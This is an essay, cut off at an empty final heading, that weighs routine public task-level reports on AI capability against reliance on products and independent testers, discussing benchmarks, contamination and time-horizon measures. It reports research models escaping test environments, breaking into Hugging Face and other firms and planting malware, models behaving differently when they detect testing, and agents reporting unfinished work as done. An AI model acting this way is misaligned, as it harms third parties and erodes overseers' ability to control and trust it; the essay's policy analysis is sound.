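# Whether the public can know what AI systems can do, and the case for routine reports on their performance by task

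## What AI capability means and where public information about it comes from

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's capability is what it can do when given suitable instructions, tools and computing time. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are networks trained on very large amounts of text. They can write, program and, with the right software, carry out office work over many steps. The strongest belong to private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies choose which models to release, which tests to run and which results to publish. Everyone else relies on what the companies disclose and what outsiders can learn by using the products. Stanford University researchers wrote in a 2026 report that "the most capable systems are now the least transparent," as quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*.

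One proposed remedy is the task-level report, a published account of how well a named system does a specified kind of work and under what test conditions. Whether such reports are needed depends on what existing information can show.

### Capability and performance

Checking supplier invoices is a useful example because it is routine, common and fairly easy to score. A firm orders 200 chairs at an agreed price. When the invoice arrives, a clerk compares it with the purchase order, and often with the warehouse's record of what was delivered, then approves it for payment or holds it if something does not match.

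Suppose an AI system correctly checks 54 of 60 test invoices. That result is its performance on one occasion, from which its capability has to be inferred. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed in 2024 that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a definition that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, takes "trying" to mean producing output that makes most sense as an attempt at the task, which need not involve wanting anything. A model that replies with a neat summary of an invoice has not tried to check it, so the reply is weak evidence about whether it could. *Just aware enough* (2026) highlights two other parts of the definition. Success must be reliable, so one lucky success is not enough, and it must not be a coincidence, which rules out a system that has memorised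 the answers to those 60 invoices.

Burden also gives the distinction a mathematical form. A task is a family of instances, each fixed by some parameters, which for an invoice might be the number of lines, the currency and whether the goods came in one delivery or several. The expected score of system π on instance μ is ψ(π, μ), and a test result is the average of ψ over whatever mix of instances the tester drew. If a system gets 95% of simple invoices right and 60% of those with several deliveries, it will score 88% on a test with four simple invoices to every hard one, and 67% on the reverse mix. Testing for capability means finding the range of parameters over which ψ stays high. This is closer to what a finance manager wants to know, since the point of the test is to predict how the system will do on next month's work. It is also much harder, because the tester has to understand what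 makes an invoice difficult, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Model and product

A model is the trained network. A customer uses a product, which combines one or more models with instructions, tools, filters and other software. A product for processing invoices might add a program that reads scanned pages, a link to the purchasing database and a rule that sends every large bill to a person. A model's harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

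*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can change while the model stays the same. Each model had to build an agent, a program that works through a task on its own, to check invoices. The model had to learn the rules by questioning a simulated business user who gave details only when asked. The researchers then ran the finished agent on 60 invoices that the model had never seen. Each model built its agent three times, and the researchers kept the lowest of the three scores for each invoice. The table gives the averages out of 100, with and without instructions to write practice tests and use them to improve the agent.

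| Model | Harness | With practice tests | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | The researchers' own | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 16 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | The researchers' own | 26 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 82 | 55 |

These differences can't all be credited to the harness. A single unusable build brings a score to zero, and across all seven tasks the practice-test instructions changed scores by no more than the ordinary variation between builds. The companies' own tools also ran without the budget limits of the researchers' harness. Still, GPT-5.5 scored 11 on invoices in one set-up and 81 in another, so neither score means much unless the set-up is reported with it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is Canadian government guidance, asks testers to specify the configuration they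 tested.

Sometimes the gap between model and product is deliberate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that stop it from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A member of the public who tests Fable on such work therefore learns mostly about its safeguards rather than what the model can do.

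### What failing and passing a test prove

A system may fail a test because the tester did a poor job of elicitation, the effort to get its best performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a psychological test by misunderstanding the question. With software, the cause can be as trivial as a formatting error. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran fifteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 24 tasks, and one small model completed none of them. In 60 of its 72 runs, which included variants of the tasks, its last message was a request to use a tool in a format that the surrounding software could not read, so the run ended and counted as a failure.

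A model's score also depends on how much computing it can use during the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute let models use far more text than published tests usually allow and submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and by about as much on a set of twelve hard mathematics problems. Scores barely changed on a medical test and a programming test. Part of the gain on the expert questions came from telling the model whether each answer was right, which users can't do when they don't know the answer themselves. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

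A pass can mislead just as badly. In one task, Zhu and colleagues asked fifteen models to match invoices with purchase orders and delivery records, and ten succeeded. When the researchers corrected a delivery record partway through, six of those ten failed, and none of the other five passed. They ran each version only once, so chance accounts for some of this, and the models were fairly small rather than the leading commercial ones. In another experiment, on twelve tasks that involved changing records, the system gave an unclear reply to the model's first attempt at the change. Models completed 67 of 180 runs when the change had gone through, about as many as normal, but only 14 when it had not. In most runs with an unclear reply, the model neither checked the record nor successfully tried again, and it usually submitted the work as finished.

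Averages hide another kind of unreliability, which is variation between a model's attempts at the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 built three invoice-checkers for Srivastava and colleagues, and they averaged 72 out of 100. The figure falls to 25 if only the lowest of the three scores on each invoice is counted. A firm that commissioned one checker would not know which of the three it had.

### Benchmarks and how they wear out

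A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In a held-out test, the items stay secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. Saturation occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between systems. If five products all score 98 or 99 on the invoice test, their order is probably noise.

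Contamination can be severe. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The experimenters let each model keep writing after it had answered a test question. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of one well-known coding benchmark this way. Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the best of the four, but fell to 68.6, the worst, when the experimenters marked every leaked item wrong. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but two of the other models lost less than two points under it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting scores on that leading programming benchmark because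 gains had come to reflect how much of the test a model had seen in training.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that keeping a test set private prevents only one cause of inflated scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. It found no clear difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle whether privacy helps. Saturation can also be a good sign, if the test was sound and the systems have mastered the task.

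A test is valid to the degree that it measures what its users take it to measure. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, gives the example of an 87% score that Anthropic presented as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". The test consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer such questions, but it falls far short of showing that the model can write a research paper or run an accounts department.

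### Where public information comes from

The fullest single source is usually the system card, which a developer publishes, usually at release, to describe a model's tests and risks. A recent example is Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company can test the model without the public version's safeguards, which most outsiders cannot do. But it also chooses the tests, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* documents that developers change their methods so often that figures from successive cards are often not comparable.

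Independent tests, such as the two that used invoices, let outsiders compare several companies' models under the same conditions. They cover only the models that testers can access, and their tasks tend to be tidier than real work. They can also become too easy to show the limits of a strong model. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so METR could not set a firm upper limit on what the model could do.

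Governments also test models, sometimes with better access. The study by McFadyen and colleagues includes results for Mythos Preview, a version that Anthropic supplied to the institute, on 71 hacking exercises and a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities that an ordinary customer could not safely explore. But they reflect a government's priorities, and these particular tests do not show whether a model can match a delivery record.

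Some tests rely on expert judgement, with people from a profession setting the tasks or marking the answers. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, published 480 tasks by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, with marking criteria. Using experts brings a test closer to what an employer would accept, but it is slow and expensive. The results also date quickly. The best score in January 2026 was 24%, from a model that Google has since replaced.

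Usage data record what people use an AI system for. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series that began in 2025, sorts samples of conversations by the type of work involved. It could show that many firms now give their invoices to Claude, but not how many wrong payments followed.

The last source is people's own experience, which is quick and easy to gather and often turns up things no tester thought to look for. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In one of them, the creator of Claude Code, who works for Anthropic, called the model the biggest step up since the previous November. Anthropic also chose which feedback from early-access customers to print in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. Readers can't tell from either collection how many people tried the same things and were disappointed.

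### Three questions in one

"Can the public know what AI can do?" is really three questions, and the answers may differ.

The public can largely find out how released AI products handle invoices. Anyone with a subscription and a few hundred correctly labeled invoices can test a product, and the results hold at least until the company changes something inside it.

The search for the best that a released model can do has no obvious end, because someone may always find a better harness or pay for more computing time. On a benchmark of command-line work, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving at the largest budget. Outsiders can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities more easily than an upper bound, and safeguards prevent them from testing some abilities at all.

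Outsiders cannot run an unreleased model to find out what it can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the public had to rely on the company's statements about it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that at first only selected testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and promised further details in a system card at launch. A company may also use a model internally without ever releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment, and then there is no launch at which it has to publish anything.

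There are four competing views on what to do about this. Supporters of routine public reports want somebody to regularly publish how well named systems do specified tasks, so that people outside the companies can follow changes. Opponents of a new reporting scheme say that people can try the products themselves and that independent testers already supply the rest of the information. Others would send the detailed information to governments and to auditors with inside access, who might publish only high-level summaries. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discusses this arrangement. Finally, some critics of testing doubt that scores can show what a system can do, no matter who collects or reads them.

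## The case for routine public reports on what AI can do, task by task

The argument for routine public reports has grown up piecemeal since about 2021, mostly in proposals addressed to governments. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Voters, workers, schools, buyers and legislators make decisions that depend on what AI can do now.
2. Companies with a stake in the answer hold much of the information.
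3. The information goes out of date within months.
4. An overall score does not tell anyone how well a system does a particular job.
5. Therefore somebody should publish reports regularly, task by task, for everyone to read.

All four premises are at least partly true. The last part of the conclusion, that everyone should be able to read the reports, is the hardest to derive from them.

### Decisions that depend on AI as it is now

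A school that sets take-home essays needs to know whether the AI products its pupils use can write a passable one. Governments sometimes need similar information. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed in public over whether one of the company's products was too dangerous to sell. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Anthropic denied that the technique at issue was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same. Comparable tests of several companies' models would do much to settle whether rival models can.

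The premise is weaker for decisions whose effects unfold over years. A student choosing a degree or a legislator drafting a law that will stay in force for a decade needs a forecast more than a current score. For them, a series of past reports is more useful than the newest one because it shows how fast performance on a task has been changing.

Publishing test results can lead a company to improve its products, as an example in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) shows. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies, and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response. The next year the US standards agency, NIST, published its own results for more than a hundred facial recognition systems, with 1,200 pages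 of technical analysis. Gender Shades was close to a task-level report, because outsiders tested named products on a specified task and published the results. But it is only one case, and IBM had good reason to fix such an embarrassing fault.

### What the companies hold

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 article in a newsletter on AI policy, gives two examples of how disclosure depends on the company. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. Outside testers can fill only some of the gap. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they often share a single connection with a cap on its use and can't finish a thorough evaluation before release.

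Thorsten Holz gave the strongest recent statement of this premise in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*. Holz, a computer security researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, argues that the most important findings about leading AI systems are also the hardest to verify, because the results of tests on unreleased models mostly stay inside the companies. As evidence, he cites disclosures made in the preceding weeks by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, each of which said that its research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems.

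OpenAI's incident happened in July 2026 during a run of ExploitGym, which Holz helped develop to test whether models can exploit real software vulnerabilities. The models gained unrestricted internet access and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. The Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity* explains that they had apparently assumed, wrongly, that the company held information that would help them with the test. They included both a publicly released model and an unreleased one, according to Freedman and Hadfield (2026) in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had hacked three other firms some months before, when a contractor mistakenly put a test environment online. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody had noticed at the time.

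Holz writes that people outside the labs had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That is slightly too strong for the OpenAI incident, because Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, as Freedman and Hadfield acknowledge. An outsider could therefore see signs of the break-in, though not necessarily what caused it. The claim fits the Anthropic incidents much better.

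But a quarterly report on how well released products write essays or check invoices would have revealed none of this. In these incidents, models did things nobody had asked them to do, and at least one of the models was unreleased. As a remedy, Freedman and Hadfield instead want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which licensed outside organisations would check companies' safety measures. (Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes the idea.) The incidents are good evidence that the public relies on companies to disclose such behaviour voluntarily, but much weaker evidence that task-level reports would change that.

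A better argument for such reports is that much of the relevant information doesn't exist yet. OpenAI probably does not know how often its products misread a small builder's invoices, because it has had little reason to find out. A disclosure law can't reveal a figure that nobody has measured, so somebody has to run the test.

### How quickly results expire

ExploitGym also shows how fast a result can become misleading. According to the Max Planck Society, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of ExploitGym's 898 vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited 15, so anyone who knew only that result would have underestimated the best system about tenfold.

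Tests go out of date, as scores do. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors created Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring more than 90% on popular benchmarks, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Models have since improved a good deal on that exam too. A routine report would therefore need a budget for writing new tests, which is a bigger commitment than running the old ones on each new model.

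Findings that AI can't do a task usually go out of date faster than findings that it can, though. A product that can reliably match invoices to deliveries this year will usually still be able to next year, unless the company changes or withdraws it. But if no product can do it this year, the next release may be able to. This is the main reason to publish reports frequently. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so an annual report could easily list failures that were two models out of date.

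### Why one score is not enough

*Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns against reading too much into a benchmark. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad does not show that a system can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability. An employer who assumes from a high overall score that a system can do a particular job well makes the same mistake on a larger scale. Even on one narrow job, performance can vary widely with the set-up, as it did in the invoice tests.

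Overall scores help a buyer draw up a shortlist and a newspaper reader see whether AI is improving, but a school or an accounts department can learn little from them about whether a system can do its work. Task-level reports would be more useful for that. Even so, a job is made up of many tasks, and a system that does nine out of ten well may or may not be able to replace the person who does all ten.

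### Why the reports should be public

If information about what AI can do goes out of date quickly, somebody has to collect it regularly, and if one score is not enough, they have to collect it by task. They should also publish it, because a confidential briefing would be enough only if nobody but ministers and regulators had decisions to make.

The argument for publication therefore depends on the voters, workers and schools in the first premise. Transformer quotes the AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who argued that deliberation about regulation "is simply impossible" when the public does not know what companies are building. Publication also lets rivals and academics check the tests for mistakes. But some results could help people misuse a system. Because anyone can read published results for free, no single reader has much reason to fund the work.

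### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the most developed early plan. It was written for governments, and publication was only one part of it. They thought governments learned about AI mainly by convening experts from time to time, which was too slow. They proposed that governments measure AI systematically and monitor it by repeating the measurements to detect changes. Their list of things a government might want to know begins with how effective a system is at a particular task.

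They would have governments measure bias, robustness (whether a system still works when conditions change) and wider effects on society for systems already in use. To track new capabilities, governments would follow research papers, benchmark results, and the data and computing that go into new systems. They would also assess how mature the technology is in areas that matter to them. Britain, for example, might review AI for medical diagnosis, work out where National Health Service data could improve it, and then run competitions.

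Where no good test existed, governments could pay for one. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of robotics, where tests are expensive because the equipment breaks and every laboratory is different. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held an annual contest in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. As Whittlestone and Clark understood it, the company dropped the contest because it was disappointed with the progress. A public series of results should include years of slow progress, but a company has no particular reason to keep paying for tests through those years.

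They claimed six benefits:

- checking whether products comply with regulations
- ranking products, much as the Energy Star label does for energy efficiency
- putting assessments of AI's impact on a common footing
- comparing countries' AI industries
- directing research money
- giving early warning of risks and opportunities

The rankings come closest to a public task-level report. Whittlestone and Clark expected them to inform buyers and to make companies compete for the top places. That incentive also tempts companies to train their systems for the test.

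They suggested starting with eight pilot projects. Governments could study who is represented in AI datasets, compare national research strengths, hold competitions in areas that matter for policy, and fund better tests in commercially important fields. They could also track the use of AI for economically relevant tasks, record cases of harm, follow adoption by sector, and monitor who controls the talent, data and computing.

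The state would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as the combined datasets and search tools. Universities, companies and other third parties could do much of the specialised work under contract. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a strong government role so that the results would fit real policy decisions and civil servants would build expertise. They feared creating a measurement body that policymakers would ignore, so they wanted to start with small projects requested by a particular department.

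According to one footnote, governments would not seek more access to company information than an ordinary customer could expect, although companies might privately share information about emerging security threats. A scheme on those terms could have tested every released product, but it would have had no right to see the research models that broke into other companies in 2026.

### What has happened since

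Clark (2023) developed the research-tracking side of the plan in *Information Markets and AI Development*. The chapter describes how AI researchers use shared metrics to regulate themselves informally, and recommends that governments build systems to monitor AI publications and connect them to policymaking. Such monitoring works only if companies publish their research. Two months after the chapter appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4 and, citing competition and safety, left the model's size, training method and training compute out of its technical report.

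The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) takes up that example. The institute, a British research body, reviewed the existing monitors and found many of them fragile. Small organisations ran several, some relied on volunteers, and the big annual surveys could be out of date well before the next edition. It concluded that a government should use powers that private monitors lack, including compulsory disclosure if necessary, which goes well beyond the access an ordinary customer has. It also warned that policy based purely on benchmarks could steer money to tools that do not serve society, so task-level scores would be only part of the monitoring it wanted.

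The institute's most useful comparison for incidents like those of 2026 is with workplace injuries and data breaches. European law requires companies to report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours. Such systems don't depend on a company's goodwill, though they do suffer from under-reporting. The institute proposed three pilots for Britain: a national record of AI harms, regular data on computing use, and advance notice to the government of large training runs.

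Parts of these plans now exist. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation give two governments the in-house expertise that Whittlestone and Clark wanted. In 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and the US defence research agency DARPA ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the computing used to train a general-purpose model passes a threshold. The United States introduced a similar reporting rule by executive order in 2023, but a new president revoked the order in 2025. Both proposals recommend government ownership partly for continuity, but the revocation shows that government ownership does not guarantee it.

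No one seems to publish a regular public series on how well named AI products do ordinary work. The nearest official effort is probably the OECD's AI capability indicators, which rate the technology as a whole on broad abilities. Anthropic's Economic Index is the best-known record of which tasks people use AI for. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, private companies would fund monitoring that suited their own interests. Clark's own company, Anthropic, now supplies the leading example of private monitoring. The index may well be accurate, but Anthropic decides what it covers and whether it continues.

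### How far the comparison with official statistics holds

The Ada Lovelace Institute also points to inflation figures, which combine thousands of prices into one estimate that governments and the public can use. It quotes Alexandre Lamfalussy, who headed the forerunner of the European Central Bank and said in 1996 that nothing was more important for monetary policy than good statistics. He argued that officials need statistics to choose a policy, explain it in public and judge afterwards whether it worked.

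People trust these figures largely because of how statistical offices behave. The offices do not sell the goods whose prices they collect. They publish their methods, correct their mistakes publicly, and announce release dates in advance, which makes it hard for a minister to delay or withhold a bad figure. They also keep their definitions stable. Most countries count people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for it and have recently looked for it, so this year's rate means much the same as last year's. An AI tester could copy nearly all of this. For instance, it could name the products, tasks and publication date beforehand, then publish whatever it found.

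The methods of price statistics are harder to apply to AI because it changes so quickly. When a new phone replaces an old one, price statisticians can compare the two while both are on sale and link the series at that point. Testers could likewise run an old test and a harder one on the same systems for one edition of the report. But the link is useful only while the old test still separates good systems from better ones, which it can't do if every system already scores 98.

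AI test scores also have no common unit, whereas a price index adds up amounts in one currency, weighted by what households spend. Testers could weight tasks by the wages employers pay for them, but a score of 80 on invoices would still not mean the same as a score of 80 on essays. The comparison with inflation is therefore a poor argument for a single AI index, and readers would have to rely on the separate results for each task.

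The most serious difference is that AI developers can train a system for the test. A shopkeeper gains little by cutting the price of the one loaf counted in the price index, but a higher score can bring an AI developer customers and investment. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed start to pursue the measure instead of its purpose. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, so economic statistics have the problem too, but it is worse in AI because the same commercial pressures shape both the systems and the tests. Secret test items help against developers who train on the answers, but they help less when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, a growing problem that Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described to Axios.

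## The case that products and independent tests already tell the public enough

One reason to leave things as they are is that if developers train their systems for whichever test matters most, they could be most tempted to train for an official one. Another is that people outside the companies already learn a great deal about AI systems without an official test.

More than a billion people use AI systems. Generative AI, which produces text and images, reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The personal computer and the internet both took longer. A teacher who wonders whether a chatbot can write a passable essay on *Macbeth* can paste in the exact question, which no national report will cover, and read the answer a minute later.

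Businesses can be more systematic, and testing models on their own tasks gives them about the best evidence they could get about that work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. But Fable 5.1 drew basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

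Independent testers also publish quickly. On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a full set of scores in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The newsletter Latent.Space described its practical trials the same day in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) compared the model with Fable 5.1 on a personal AI agent within a week of the launch. An official report would probably have taken months to cover the same model.

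This is a good case for well-informed buyers. Whether it holds for everyone else depends on what the independent tests measure.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known independent measure converts test results into a length of human work. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, *t*. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success:

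p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 0.8, which is h × 4^(−1/β). If *h* is eight hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among eight-hour tasks, so it is not 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and solved the rest some of the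 time.

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it added longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

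METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check its calculations. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis for the forum LessWrong with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) had itself corrected a modelling mistake that inflated the horizons of recent models, and the correction cut some of them by 20%.

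A tenfold increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend is more certain than any single horizon, but horizons can double at a steady rate without AI systems improving at a steady rate.

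### The Remote Labor Index and GDPval

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients. The projects cover 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. In one, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

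The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase must come from improvements to the testers' set-up. They gave each model up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 still did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 under the improved set-up, though with a larger budget to cover its higher prices.

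AI models do not succeed less often on the projects that take people longer, so the Center for AI Safety could not fit METR's curve to the results. Current models cannot do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some jobs that take people hours. The claim that AI can do a week's work therefore applies only to software and neighbouring fields.

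OpenAI's GDPval covers more occupations. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals devised the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average, and experts pick the better of the AI's work and a human's or call it a tie. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best model in February 2026 won or tied 74% of the time. The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was 4%. Both tests used human judges, but they would have given the public very different answers about how much remote work AI could do.

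OpenAI created GDPval and is also one of the developers it ranks. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it gave no GDPval score, as EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Artificial Analysis, however, runs its own version of the test, using the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. Astra scored about 80 points lower on that version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's in about 39% of direct comparisons.

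This is some of the best evidence for the view that independent testers are enough, because an outsider reported a disappointing result that the developer's announcement did not include. But in the version of the test that Brand and Burnham describe, another AI model grades the work, and there is no human work to compare it with. The test can therefore show that Astra fell behind Sol, but not how often either matches a professional.

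### Two indices, two winners

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI each combine an AI model's scores on many tests into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Epoch's index comes from a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This lets Epoch compare AI models that were not run on the same tests, if other models' results link those tests.

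The table compares Artificial Analysis's launch-day scores with Epoch's, which Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Artificial Analysis, overall | Artificial Analysis, coding agents | Epoch, overall | Epoch, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 70 | 164 | 167 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 67 | 166 | 164 |

Fable leads on both measures of programming, but the overall winner depends on the index. Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics benchmarks, which helps explain its higher place on Epoch's index. Neither index is wrong, since there is no single correct way to weight mathematics against programming. For a buyer who wants software written, the programming scores are more useful than the totals because they agree on the leader.

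The totals also change after publication. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch's score for Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by late October, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That rise is as large as Astra's lead in the table, although Astra was still ahead in October.

### Who pays the testers, and who lets them in

METR and the Center for AI Safety are nonprofits that depend largely on donations. Scale AI, whose staff run the human grading for the Remote Labor Index, sells data to AI developers. OpenAI pays for GDPval. Artificial Analysis sells services to businesses. Epoch relies on grants and some commissioned work, including FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see most of it, and its launch announcement for Astra highlighted a 98% score on the hardest tier. None of this shows that anyone has distorted a result, but testers with no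 commercial ties to the companies they rank are rarer than the word "independent" suggests.

Access is a more practical constraint. Anyone can pay to test a released model, but publishing results on launch day usually requires early access from the developer, which OpenAI gave Latent.Space. The advocacy group Torchbearer Community points out that outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms. A tester who annoys a company may therefore lose early access.

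Governments can interrupt access to models too. US export controls stopped the Remote Labor Index's trial of Fable 5 after 218 projects, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Fable 5 would have kept its lead even if it had failed the remaining 22 projects. Unreleased models are even harder for outsiders to assess. METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic in October 2026, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

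### Work that the tests leave out

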